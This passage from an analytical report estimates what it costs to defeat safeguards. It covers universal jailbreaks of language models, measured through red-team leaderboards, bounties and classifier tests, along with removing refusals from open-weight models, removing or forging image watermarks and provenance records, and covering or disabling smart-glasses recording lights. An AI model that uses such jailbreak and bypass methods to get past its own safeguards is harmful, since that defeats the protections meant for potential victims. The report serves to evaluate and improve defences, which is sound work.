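Timm and colleagues estimate a price by dividing by the number of working jailbreaks, adjusted for how reliable each one is. If they find none, they use roughly three instead of zero, because zero would give an infinite price, which a limited test can't justify.

The three comes from a statistical rule of thumb. If three in every 1,000 possible candidates worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still contain none about 5 percent of the time. A tester who finds none in such a sample can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true share is at most three in 1,000. At that share or lower, an attacker picking at random would have to try at least 333 candidates on average, and the ">$14.2k" in FAR.AI's results is the estimated cost of trying that many.

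The bound therefore depends on the size of the test. If FAR.AI had tried twice as many candidates and again found nothing, the bound would have roughly doubled, even though the models were the same. Readers also can't use the bound to rank the models that reach it. Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 are both listed at "over $14,200" for biology, but one could be far harder to break than the other.

The $14,200 figure is an average, so a lucky attacker could pay less. If three candidates in 1,000 worked, an attacker who could afford to try only 100 would still have about a one-in-four chance of finding one that worked.

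Most importantly, the bound applies only to FAR.AI's kind of search. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies because running them on so many candidates and requests would have cost too much, though such attacks can be particularly effective against well-defended models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, whose cyber safeguards the UK institute had defeated in about six hours that spring. The two results could both be correct, because OpenAI had updated its safeguards in between and experts who adapt their approach are more dangerous than a large random search. Similarly, the US government had restricted Claude Fable 5 in June over a cybersecurity jailbreak that Anthropic then addressed, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

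Developers run far larger searches themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, published with the model of that name, reports more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks. If a suitable GPU rents for $1 to $2 an hour, an outsider would have paid between $700,000 and $1.4 million for the same search. The institute's experts found their jailbreaks in hours, so that range is not a good estimate of what a jailbreak costs.

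Gray Swan, an AI security company, keeps a public record called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes two models from November 2026 that are newer than those in FAR.AI's July tests. Attackers seeking help with chemical weapons had a 5.7 percent chance of breaking through Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards in one attempt and a 1.4 percent chance with GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, one success would take about 18 tries on average with Gemini and 71 with GPT. These percentages can't be compared with FAR.AI's prices, because one success is much less useful than a jailbreak that works on most requests in a domain.

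### What counts as a strong safeguard?

Timm and colleagues call a safeguard "weak" if a universal jailbreak costs less than $500, "moderate" from $500 to $5,000, and "strong" above that. They do not base these thresholds on what an abuser might gain.

A model's band can depend on which attacker is assumed. Gemini's cyber safeguards rate as moderate against an attacker who starts with the short test and strong against one who doesn't. The first attacker is more careful, so the safeguards should rate lower against him, but a reader who sees only the label can't tell which attacker it refers to.

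The labels are also hard to apply to real abusers. RAND's "professional opportunist" has up to $10,000 for an operation, so he could afford some jailbreaks of a strong safeguard. For someone who wants to write a few insulting messages, even a $300 search would cost far more than the messages are worth, so a weak safeguard would be enough.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, that comes closer to comparing a jailbreak's cost with what the attacker gains. The proposed system, modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws, rates jailbreaks by the capability they give the attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to deploy. A cheap jailbreak that provides nothing beyond an ordinary web search could therefore get a low rating, which FAR.AI's price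 bands do not allow for.

### Bounties and long red-team exercises

A bounty attracts people a developer would not have thought to hire. Anthropic ran one of the largest such exercises on its Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on examples that AI models generate from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round, in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over about two months attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody produced one.

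The prototype, however, refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic built a version that refused far fewer and opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025. This time 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to jailbreak it. Four got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

The second version refused less, but the questions, rules and participants had also changed, so it may or may not have been weaker.

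A successor system did better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming in which no attack got answers to all eight test questions that were as detailed as an undefended model's.

These totals are spread over many people. The 3,000 hours in the first exercise come to about 16 per person, and the 3,700 hours in the second to about 11. Hundreds of people who each spend an afternoon or two on a problem could all fail to solve it, even if one specialist could do so in a week of concentrated work. The hours in a crowd exercise are not comparable with the UK institute's, which come from a few specialists who attack models for a living. The pay was also modest, at about $15 an hour when the $55,000 is divided over all the hours spent.

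In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry. It chose participants from applicants and experts it had invited, and required them to sign non-disclosure agreements, so outsiders can infer very little from the absence of public jailbreaks.

A $25,000 prize can go unclaimed even if a jailbreak costs less than that to find, although on Schechter's reasoning an unclaimed prize suggests that the cost is at least $25,000. For example, an expert might be certain that she could find a jailbreak in 100 hours and value her time at $150 an hour, so the search would cost her $15,000. If she thinks there is only a 50% chance that she will be first and that the judges will accept her work, the prize is worth $12,500 to her, and she won't try for it.

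A criminal's odds differ from a bounty hunter's because he doesn't need to be first, satisfy any judges or answer all ten questions if three are enough. He can also use what he finds repeatedly, while a bounty hunter gets paid once.

An unclaimed bounty is better evidence when many skilled people are eligible, the developer pays every finder, and it publishes how much effort participants put in. Raising the prize until somebody claims it, as Schechter suggested, would be even more informative, because it would give the developer an actual price as well as a jailbreak to fix.

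### The cost to honest users

FAR.AI's leaderboard tests only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get the best possible result despite being useless. Any report of the price of defeating a refusal layer should therefore also give the share of harmless requests that the layer refuses.

Anthropic reported that the improved version of its first classifiers raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added about 24 percent to the cost of running the model. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, this version cut the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Its successor refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. In a million conversations, the earlier version would add 3,800 refusals, while the successor would refuse 500 times in total, and some of those refusals may have been justified.

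Even 500 wrongful refusals can be a lot compared with the number of abusers. If ten of those million conversations were real attempts to build a weapon, the filter would turn away up to 50 honest people for each attempt it stopped. Most developers would accept that ratio to stop a weapon, but perhaps not to stop spam.

The burden also falls more heavily on some users, such as vaccine researchers, who may run into a biological weapons filter every day when most people rarely do. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that misuse is easier to block when the same information has few harmless uses. This may be one reason misuse for hacking is hard to block, since people who protect a network ask many of the same questions as people who attack it. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI addresses this by reserving the most sensitive cybersecurity and biological capabilities for defenders it trusts.

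Independent testers have begun to measure both whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they still answer harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that rewards both. It combines four public tests with a new test of whether refusals hold up under common attacks. But a developer can't tell from one combined score whether an extra hour of resistance is worth another thousand wrongful refusals, because that depends on the harm the extra hour would prevent.

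### Models that anyone can download

All the prices so far are for models that run on the developer's own computers. Developers have much less control over open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download and run. Users can cheaply remove the trained-in refusals and switch off any accompanying filters. The developer also can't repair a weakness in copies that other people already have, so a bypass keeps working on those copies. Davies estimated that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

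FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, 98 to 100 percent of the time in every domain tested. They didn't need to alter the weights, since a public jailbreak for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged. DeepSeek could have trained the new model to resist that attack before release, so the failure came from neglect as well as the model's open weights.

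Open-weight models also limit how much safeguards on closed models can achieve, because abusers can turn to a free alternative that soon catches up. In 2026 the institute found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to 10 months through most of 2025. An expensive refusal layer on a new closed model may therefore delay abusers' access to its hacking abilities by only about half a year. The institute argues that this delay is still worth having because defenders can use it to prepare.

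The developer of an open-weight model can filter hazardous material out of the training data to try to keep the model from learning it. Removing a model's refusals gives an abuser only the abilities the model already has. If the model was trained on filtered data, he has to find the missing material and train the model on it himself.

The institute tested this approach in October 2026 on open-weight protein models, which learn from biological data instead of ordinary text. It found that the filtering was effective and spared the models' other abilities, but was "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning" (further training on a smaller set of data). The protection is therefore likely to be most useful where the missing data are hard to get. If the data are freely available, an abuser mainly needs computing time and enough skill to run the training, which has to be done only once.

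## Tests of watermarks and provenance metadata

An abuser who wants to pass off a synthetic picture as a photograph already has the picture, with its watermark and metadata, on his own computer. The developer can no longer change those marks and may never learn that somebody has tampered with them, whereas it can repair a chatbot that gives harmful answers because it runs the chatbot itself. The abuser's gain from defeating the marks depends on how many viewers check for them and what those viewers conclude when they find none.

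### How an invisible watermark works

SynthID-Image is Google's watermark for AI-generated pictures. Google has put it on more than ten billion images and video frames, according to *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025). One neural network, the encoder, slightly changes the pixels of a finished picture. A second, the decoder, gives any picture a score, and a picture that scores above a chosen threshold counts as watermarked. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use the same watermark for all its image generators, including future ones.

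During training, the encoder marks a picture, software edits the result at random, for example by cropping or compressing it, and the decoder has to tell it apart from unmarked pictures with similar edits. If *f* is the encoder, *g* the decoder, *x* a picture and *τ* a random edit, the training looks for the *f* and *g* that

**minimise the average of error(*g*(*τ*(*f*(*x*)))) + error(*g*(*τ*(*x*))), while *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ *ε***

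The first term covers marked pictures that the decoder misses, and the second covers unmarked pictures that it wrongly flags. The function *d* measures how different two pictures look, and *ε* is the largest difference Google accepts. A larger *ε* allows a stronger mark that survives heavier editing, but people may notice it.

A watermark can also carry a short message, such as which company's generator made the picture. SynthID-O, the version that Google offers to partners, fits 136 bits into a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. A longer message makes it harder to keep the mark both invisible and robust. A robust mark can leave visible flaws. The decoder for StegaStamp, an older research system, found practically every mark after software had added noise or reduced the picture's quality, but human raters noticed more flaws in StegaStamp's pictures than in those of any other system in the comparison.

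The threshold involves a second trade-off, between missed marks and false alarms. Gowal and colleagues set each system's threshold so that it would wrongly flag about 0.1 percent of unmarked pictures, then applied 30 common edits to 10,000 photographs. SynthID-O detected 99.98 percent of marked pictures when the edits varied randomly in strength and 99.72 percent when every edit was at its strongest. The best competing system detected 90.62 and 83.37 percent. The edits were ones that ordinary people make on their phones, so these figures measure how well the mark survives everyday sharing, not deliberate attempts to remove it.

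Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent can be a problem for a large platform. Suppose a platform checks a million pictures, of which 10,000 carry the watermark. The detector finds nearly all of them but also flags 990 unmarked pictures, so about 9 percent of its alarms are false. If only 1,000 of the million carry the watermark, half the alarms are false. The platform could raise the threshold, but it would then miss more fakes that people have edited. It could also let the detector give no answer in doubtful cases, which Gowal and colleagues recommend considering.

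### What Google assumes about attackers

Gowal and colleagues classify attackers by their aims, knowledge and resources. Attackers may want to remove a watermark or forge one, and may try to steal the networks or their secret keys as a step towards either. They may know only the detector's output for pictures they submit, or they may have the complete decoder. Having the same picture with and without its watermark makes an attack much easier. Their resources are mainly computing power and the number of pictures they can submit.

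Google considers perfect security impossible and tries to make the most important attacks "as difficult and expensive as possible". For attackers who can't see inside the networks, it aims to make attacks computationally infeasible at scale. This goal concerns the effort needed for each use, so meeting it could stop a scammer who needs thousands of clean pictures, while someone willing to spend a week on one picture might still succeed.

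Researchers have removed current image watermarks at low cost. In Microsoft's report, Young and colleagues expect that sophisticated attackers can remove even the most robust ones.

Repairing a watermarking system helps less than repairing a chatbot. Google can update the decoder at any time, but it can't re-mark pictures already in circulation, so the decoder has to keep recognising old versions of the watermark. A new encoder may force someone who removes marks to find a new method for new pictures, but someone who forges marks could keep using the old version for as long as the decoder accepts it.

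### Traces that removal leaves behind

An abuser who removes a watermark usually wants the picture to pass as ordinary, and fails if the removal leaves detectable traces. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) tested six published removal methods for such traces. For each method, they trained a detector on its output and on ordinary pictures, and set the threshold to flag about 1 percent of the ordinary ones. Each detector caught at least 99 percent of the pictures altered by its method. A single detector for all six methods caught 97.62 percent.

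They also ran five of the methods on 150 watermarked pictures each and checked whether the watermark was gone, the picture stayed close to the original, and the trace detector failed to flag it. Only one of the 750 results met all three conditions.

An abuser who knows which detector will be used can evade it for a while. In one experiment, Goonatilake and Ateniese adjusted a method's output to fool a particular detector, and 99.97 percent of the pictures got past it. A newly trained detector then separated the same pictures perfectly from ordinary ones. A defender who keeps retraining can therefore continue to detect the method's output, provided he can get examples of it. The experiments do not show that a detector would work on a method it was not trained on, so an abuser with a private method runs less risk of detection.

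False alarms limit where such a detector is useful. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, a platform that checked a million ordinary photographs would wrongly flag 10,000. The result is much more useful to a journalist or investigator who already suspects a particular picture. Traces make successful removal considerably harder for an abuser who expects that kind of scrutiny, but they make no difference to a scammer whose victim will never check.

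Better removal tools may also leave fewer traces. Goonatilake and Ateniese proved that, under idealised assumptions, a removal method could produce pictures with exactly the same statistics as ordinary ones. Present methods fall well short of that.

### What a proof of security assumes

Some watermarks come with a mathematical proof that certain attackers can't remove them. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) describes one for diffusion models, which turn a set of random numbers into a picture step by step. The scheme puts the watermark in those starting numbers, which still look random to anyone without the secret key. The detector works backwards from the picture to estimate the starting numbers, then checks them for the watermark.

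An earlier scheme of this kind protected every picture with the same secret transformation. Its designers had proved it secure against attackers who could collect watermarked pictures but couldn't use the detector. Lee and Chang showed that an attacker who can send the detector a batch of queries can work out the secret. This may take a lot of work, but he has to do it only once, and the secret then helps him attack every picture with little further work. Lee and Chang's own scheme adds a fresh transformation for each picture, so an attacker can't reuse what he learns about one picture on the next.

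Lee and Chang proved that an attacker has practically no better chance of removing their watermark than someone who adds random noise about 1.4 times as strong as the attacker's changes. The proof assumes that the key stays secret and that the attacker can't break standard cryptography, chooses all queries before seeing any answers, and changes the starting numbers by no more than a fixed amount.

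The last assumption matters most for an abuser, who cares whether the picture still looks good, not how much it differs from the original. Goonatilake and Ateniese discuss an earlier theoretical result that an attacker with enough resources can defeat even a strong watermark if he can make many changes and check that each one preserves the picture's quality. The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about what the attacker can do. The guarantee is also relative, since it offers little protection if the stronger noise would destroy the mark anyway.

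Batched access is a realistic assumption. Lee and Chang point out that Google already lets the public check pictures for SynthID and has announced a service that would let software do so in bulk. Viewers need to be able to check for a watermark to benefit from it, but attackers can use any public detector to test their work. Young and colleagues therefore recommend further protection, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a company makes its detector public.

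### How signed metadata works and how files lose it

The signature on C2PA metadata covers the statements about a file and the file's hash, a short code that changes if the file changes. A viewer's software checks the signature, looks up the signer on a list of trusted signers, and recomputes the hash. More than 6,000 members and affiliates now support the format, according to Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*.

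A valid signature shows who signed the statements and that nobody has changed them since, but not that they are true, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) emphasises. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticises the standard for leaving some parts of a file outside the check, so someone can change those parts and the file will still pass.

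Provenance metadata is also easy to lose. Some social media sites remove metadata from every file that users upload, as Young and colleagues note. An abuser who posts a picture on such a site defeats the safeguard with no extra time, money or skill, and may not even know that the metadata existed. An honest photographer who posts there loses the proof that her picture is real.

Keeping the provenance record attached to a picture would solve only part of the problem. Platforms commonly compress pictures, and after any compression a picture no longer matches the hash in its record, even if it looks the same. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms consider adding a new signed record when they alter a file.

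A watermark that points to a stored copy can help to recover a lost record. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from metadata, watermarks and fingerprints, which are codes computed from a picture's appearance and kept in a database, and found that only 20 gave high confidence. If a platform has removed the record and compressed the picture, the watermark may still lead to the stored copy, but the hash will no longer match and confidence will be low. They recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results and that companies consider giving forensic investigators access to the rest. Recovery through watermarks would therefore help investigators more than ordinary viewers.

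For now, viewers can infer almost nothing from a missing provenance record, because most files have never had one. That could change as more cameras and editing programs add records and people grow suspicious of pictures without them. An abuser who removed a record would then raise suspicion, but so would a witness who filmed an atrocity on an old phone that doesn't add records.

Young and colleagues write that California's AI Transparency Act will require large platforms, from January 2027, to retain provenance data that follows a recognised standard, where technically feasible, and to let users inspect it. If platforms comply, abusers will at least have to remove the data themselves, though this is easy for an ordinary user, according to the report.

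### Removing a true mark and forging a false one

Removing a mark and forging one differ in both cost and gain. Removal only makes a synthetic picture look like the many that never had a mark, while forgery lets a false claim about a picture's origin pass a check.

| What the abuser does | What it costs him | What he gains |
|---|---|---|
| Loses the signed record of a synthetic picture | Nothing on a platform that strips it | Little while most pictures have no record |
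| Removes the watermark from a synthetic picture | Little for a skilled person, though traces may remain | Nothing if an unmarked generator would serve him as well |
| Puts a false AI watermark on a real photograph | Depends on his access to the watermarking system | A reason for others to dismiss real evidence |
| Puts a false camera record on a synthetic picture | The cost of getting a signature that checkers trust | Apparent proof that the picture is real |

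An abuser can avoid having to remove a watermark by using an open-weight image generator that doesn't add one. If its pictures are good enough for his purpose, he gains nothing from removing a watermark, so *G* in the break-even condition for removal is zero. Making watermarks harder to remove therefore helps mainly against people who need a better generator than the unmarked ones, or who already use a popular product.

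Forging a trusted camera signature has fewer substitutes than removing a watermark, because a generator that adds no watermark still cannot supply the signature. Suppose an insurer pays claims only when the photographs carry a valid camera record. Removing an AI watermark would not help a fraudster, because his picture would still lack that record. A forged record could be worth the entire payout to him.

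How hard it is to forge a record depends on who controls the signing key. Young and colleagues consider keys in a well-run data centre the safest, because the administrators have a reason to protect them. The owner of a personal computer controls everything on it, including the program that writes the record, so a signature made there is much weaker evidence. Phones protect their keys better, and some high-end cameras have secure chips. Since version 2.3, the C2PA standard has allowed certificates to record how secure the signing device is, but viewers benefit only if their software shows the difference.

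Once a forger can produce trusted signatures, each further forgery takes very little effort until somebody notices. C2PA can then remove the compromised signer from its trusted list, and the forger's later forgeries will fail on every checker that uses the updated list.

Somebody who wants to discredit a real photograph can call it fake for free, but a false watermark gives him apparently independent support for that claim. Gowal and colleagues try to make forgery harder by training SynthID to tie each mark to its picture, so that copying the mark to another picture should fail. They also suggest accepting a mark only when the picture matches a fingerprint that Google stored when it generated the picture. This would catch many forgeries, but Google would have to store and search an enormous database, and false matches become more common as the database grows.

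Even a truthful mark can mislead viewers. Photo software may use AI for a minor touch-up and correctly record this, but a viewer who sees only the label "AI" may conclude that the whole photograph is fake. Young and colleagues recommend showing which part of the picture changed and, when possible, a small copy of the original.

### Careless and determined users

Watermarks work best against people who make no effort to avoid them. Someone who generates a picture, crops it and shares it as real will probably leave a robust watermark intact, and a platform that checks for the watermark can label the picture. Metadata is less useful here because the same person may remove it by accident. Much misleading content probably comes from people like this, so a watermark can be worth having even if an expert could remove it in minutes.

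Linking watermarks to signed records also hinders hobbyists. Young and colleagues expect it to help against unsophisticated attackers, but think state agencies and organised criminals will be able to defeat watermarks, metadata and fingerprints.

For pictures with no marks, investigators can fall back on detectors that look for signs of AI generation. Microsoft researchers estimate that their detectors might be about 95 percent accurate on pictures from known generators when nobody has tried to fool them. On difficult tests, widely available detectors have had a precision below 70 percent, meaning more than three in ten of their alarms were false. Young and colleagues also warn that people will trust a good detector more, so its rare mistakes may do more damage.

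Watermarks and provenance metadata can do little about harm that doesn't depend on deception. In an internal analysis, Microsoft considered 14 kinds of risk, including harassment, extortion and fake intimate images, and for some of them it expected little benefit from any of the three methods. A fake intimate picture can humiliate the person in it even when it is labeled as AI-made, so its maker gains nothing by removing the watermark, and making the watermark impossible to remove would not protect the victim.

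### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. The transparency duties apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Under the act, the marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, taking into account "the costs of implementation" and the state of the art. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

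The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) is a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply. The European Commission and the EU's AI Board have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. The code generally requires images, audio and video to carry both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs no mark. A company may use another technique if it can prove that the result is at least as good.

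Under the code's robustness rules, marks have to survive ordinary processing such as compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning. Companies must also assess how well their marks resist deliberate removal, copying and forgery, and they decide which of these threats are plausible for their product. They report error rates, but the code sets no maximum. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies can use their own tests, and involving independent experts is optional.

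The law takes into account only the provider's costs. Neither the act's marking rule nor the code covers how much an abuser would have to spend to defeat a mark, or what he would gain. An error rate under attack means little without that information, because a watermark that survives an hour of attempts may not survive a day. Companies could record the hours, computing costs and detector queries needed for each successful attack, as testers of refusal layers already do.

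The code also requires companies to offer a free detector, and to open it to the public whenever the public may see the content. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if the detector is expensive to run, but not journalists, researchers or the authorities. Public access makes it more likely that somebody will check a picture, but it also gives attackers the access that Lee and Chang showed can be used to break a scheme designed for a private detector. The code encourages rate limits as a defence. For plain text, where watermarks are less reliable, companies may restrict the detector to verified experts.

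An abuser also benefits when viewers don't know which company's detector to use. According to the law firm Freshfields, the second draft of the code required a publicly readable watermark in audio, images and video, but the final version made it one of several options. One option is a public signpost in the content that identifies which detector software should use. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to adopt at least one option.

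The code by Bontcheva and colleagues requires companies to try to preserve metadata in files that people feed into their AI systems, to prohibit deliberate tampering in their terms of use, and not to sell tools for defeating the marks. But it is weakest where marks are easiest to lose, because it only encourages signatories that run social media platforms to preserve metadata on the files users upload. The European Commission says that its AI Office will review the code at least every two years, so a later version could require platforms to preserve this metadata.

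## Recording lights on smart glasses

Disabling the recording light on Meta's glasses is a manual job, and many wearers pay somebody else to do it. The fee is a market price for defeating the safeguard, so it measures the cost directly. Outsiders can only guess what an abuser spends to remove a watermark, because he does it in private.

### What sellers charge

The hobbyist whom 404 Media described in October 2025 charged $60. By June 2026 the trade had spread. The technology journalist Joanna Stern paid $100 for the job, according to Daring Fireball's *The Underworld Market to Remove the Recording Indicator Light on Meta Glasses* (2026). Slashdot's *Black Market Tinkerers on Facebook Marketplace Offer to Hide 'Recording Lights'* quotes her as saying she found sellers in at least 30 states, with 23 listings in the New York and New Jersey area. Columbia Journalism Review mentions another seller,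 who asked $120.

An advantage of these prices over a red team's hours is that they come from people spending their own money on the real product. With 23 listings in one area, buyers can shop around, so the fee is probably close to the value of the seller's time plus the risk he thinks he is taking. The fee also sets a minimum for the buyer's expected gain, since a person who pays $100 presumably expects at least $100 of benefit. That benefit need not come from abuse, since the users Android Authority lists include journalists in dangerous places and people who just find the blinking annoying.

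Someone who doesn't own the glasses yet has to buy them as well as pay the fee. Meta's own-brand pair costs $300, according to Road to VR's *Meta Closes Smart Glasses Privacy Loophole With New Camera-Killing Update*, so a person who buys a pair only to film in secret pays about $400 in total. The buyer also loses the warranty.

The fee also doesn't reflect the skill a buyer would need to do the job himself. If every seller stopped, a clumsy wearer would have to spend time learning and risk ruining a $300 device, which might well cost him more than $100. A handy wearer could already do the job for less than the fee.

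The law currently adds little risk for people who disable the recording light. BGR's *Ray-Ban Meta Glasses Have A Huge Privacy Problem, Thanks To Modders* notes that disabling the light isn't illegal in itself. Whether the filming is illegal depends on the setting and the state. Thirty-eight states and the District of Columbia allow a conversation to be recorded if one party consents, and that party can be the person recording. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have added a penalty for using smart glasses to record people without permission in places they generally consider private, according to LAist's *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses* (2026).

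### Meta's updates and a cheaper way round them

Until July 2026, a buyer could expect the modification to last. IPVM, which tests surveillance equipment, found that it still worked on the last software version before that month's update. This was more than 16 months after Meta publicly committed to stopping it, according to Techwalla's *Ray-Ban Meta Recording Light Removal*.

The July update was mandatory, so the buyer now has to consider the risk of losing the camera. Suppose the camera is worth $200 to him and he thinks there is a 50% chance Meta will switch it off. His expected loss is $100, which raises the expected cost of a $100 modification to $200.

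But the update did not address a much cheaper method, which is to cover the light. Engadget's *A $2 sticker let me bypass the Meta Glasses' anti-creep feature*, published at the end of July, describes a reporter's test of a kit of a dozen light covers that cost $16.99, or about $1.42 each. The glasses never detected the cover, and outdoors the reporter couldn't see the light at all. Some light showed close up or at an angle, so a wearer who talks to his victim face to face still runs some risk of being noticed. Covers for another Meta model cost $15 for ten.

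An abuser will normally choose the cheapest method that works, so after the update secret recording cost closer to $17 than to $100. The covers also leave the glasses undamaged, which makes it harder for Meta to trace who uses the covers, as Engadget points out. The covers therefore lower both the cost and the chance of getting caught (*q*) in the break-even condition. Meta replied that it was exploring ways to detect such products and disable the camera.

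On August 27 Meta announced a further update. The glasses now check the light throughout a recording, not only at the start, according to *Meta Moved Its Capture LED Check From the Start of a Recording* (Kuo, 2026). Alex Himel, the Meta vice president in charge of the glasses, argued that "only a tiny minority" try to get around the protections and that the lengths they go to show the protections are working. Kuo called this arguable and pointed to the $2 cover.

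Meta estimates that owners have tampered with less than 0.1 percent of all the glasses it has sold, Capelouto reported in September. At that rate, fewer than 7,000 of the 7 million pairs sold in 2025 would have been tampered with. The estimate probably misses most people who use covers, since the glasses don't detect them. It may also be low because many people who film in secret don't need to tamper with the light, since nobody reacts to it.

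### Do people notice the light?

Experiments with laptop webcams give some idea of how easily people miss a recording light. In *Somebody’s Watching Me?*, Portnoff, Lee and colleagues (2015) had 98 people work at laptops with a blue light next to the camera, and told them the study was about how people perform tasks on a computer. Each person spent 10 to 15 minutes reading, writing an essay, playing a game or watching a video, then did a short test on paper in front of the laptop. During each task, the webcam switched on for 10 seconds at a random moment.

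Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything unexpected had happened, then showed a list of possible events, including a light turning on. A second experiment, with 81 people, compared the light alone with the light plus a large red camera symbol that flashed on the screen.

| Task and indicator | People | Mentioned it unprompted | Picked it from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer task, light only | 98 | 28% | 45% |
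| Paper task, light only | 98 | 0% | 5% |
| Computer task, light only (second experiment) | 37 | 16% | 41% |
| Computer task, light and symbol | 44 | 66% | 93% |
| Paper task, light only (second experiment) | 37 | 3% | 5% |
| Paper task, light and symbol | 44 | 41% | 59% |

The webcam recordings support the higher figures, even though people sometimes claim to have seen something once they read it on a list. Of the 94 people who let the researchers use their recordings, 49 percent looked at the camera during the computer task and 4 percent during the paper task. Everyone did the computer task first, which could have affected the results, though Portnoff and colleagues found no sign that it did for the ordinary light.

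Of the 44 people who reported the light during the first computer task, 20 did not report that the webcam had recorded them. Some may not have realised that they could choose more than one answer, but others probably didn't know what the light meant. The red symbol made people far more likely to notice something, but no more likely to say that the webcam was recording.

These percentages don't carry over directly to glasses. A webcam light faces a person sitting at arm's length, while a stranger in the street may see the glasses for only a few seconds, from several metres away and in sunlight. But someone talking to the wearer looks straight at his face, perhaps for minutes. The paper task seems closer to the situation of a passer-by, who is near the camera but has no reason to look at it. Meta's light also blinks, which might help. When Portnoff and colleagues made a webcam light blink in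 a pilot test, people did not notice it significantly more often, but their hardware could blink the light only once every two seconds, so faster blinking might work better.

Evidence from glasses themselves is mostly informal. Columbia Journalism Review describes a YouTuber who filmed people with Meta's glasses and found that they mostly didn't know when he was recording. In *Analyzing the Use of Camera Glasses in the Wild* (2019), a wearer of Snapchat's Spectacles, which have a ring of lights, said that people in most of their clips asked what the light was. These people had noticed the light but didn't know it meant they were on camera. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a review of research on wearable devices, describes a two-week diary study of people who wear camera glasses, but notes that the study recorded the wearers' accounts of bystanders and did not measure how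 often bystanders noticed.

An abuser has more reason to pay to defeat the recording light when more people notice it. Suppose a man films 100 strangers and loses $5 worth of footage each time one notices the light and objects. A $60 modification isn't worth buying if 10 people object, because he loses only $50 by leaving the light on, but it is worth buying if 50 object, because he would lose $250.

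A more noticeable light therefore gives abusers more reason to disable it. Meta is running an advertising campaign to teach the public what the light means. If the campaign works, it will help people filmed by careless wearers, but it will also increase demand for covers. To stop more determined wearers, Meta would also have to make the light harder to defeat.

Meta could also undo some of this teaching itself. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the Financial Times reported in July that the company was testing glasses that take a photo every few seconds, and that executives had discussed keeping the light off while the glasses do this. The wearer would have no access to the raw footage, and the plans could change. But people who learn that some glasses photograph them without a light have less reason to believe that they aren't being recorded when the light is off.

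### What each design costs an abuser

The likely abuser of a webcam is a remote hacker, who may be able to keep the light off if software controls it. Developing such an attack takes skill, but he can then reuse it on other victims with almost no extra effort. Portnoff and colleagues note that most webcam lights share a circuit with the camera and come on with it, but some depend on software. They also cite researchers who made older Mac laptops record with the light off.

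A light that runs on the camera's own power closes off this easy route, provided that no software can run the camera without the light. The hacker would then have to physically alter each laptop, which is practically impossible if it is in someone else's home.

The same wiring offers much less protection on glasses, because the abuser owns them and can work on them for as long as he likes. Each pair needs to be modified by hand only once, and sellers do this for $60 to $120. A wearer may therefore pay less than a third of the price of his glasses to defeat a design that would stop nearly every remote hacker.

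Tamper detection means that an abuser who pays that fee could lose the camera as well. It also lets Meta respond to new methods with updates, as it did twice in seven weeks. But frequent checks use battery power, and a wearer who breaks the light by accident could also lose the camera. The main weakness of tamper detection, as Kuo argues, is that the glasses have to check themselves while in the hands of the person trying to defeat the check.

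Apple has applied for a patent on a design that might be harder to bypass. A secure processor would produce a signal, such as a sound, when the device is recording, and a separate secure microphone would confirm that the signal had played. An abuser would presumably have to defeat protected hardware, which could cost far more than $100. But the design is only a patent application, and Meta argues that a shutter sound loud enough for bystanders to hear would be impractical on its glasses.

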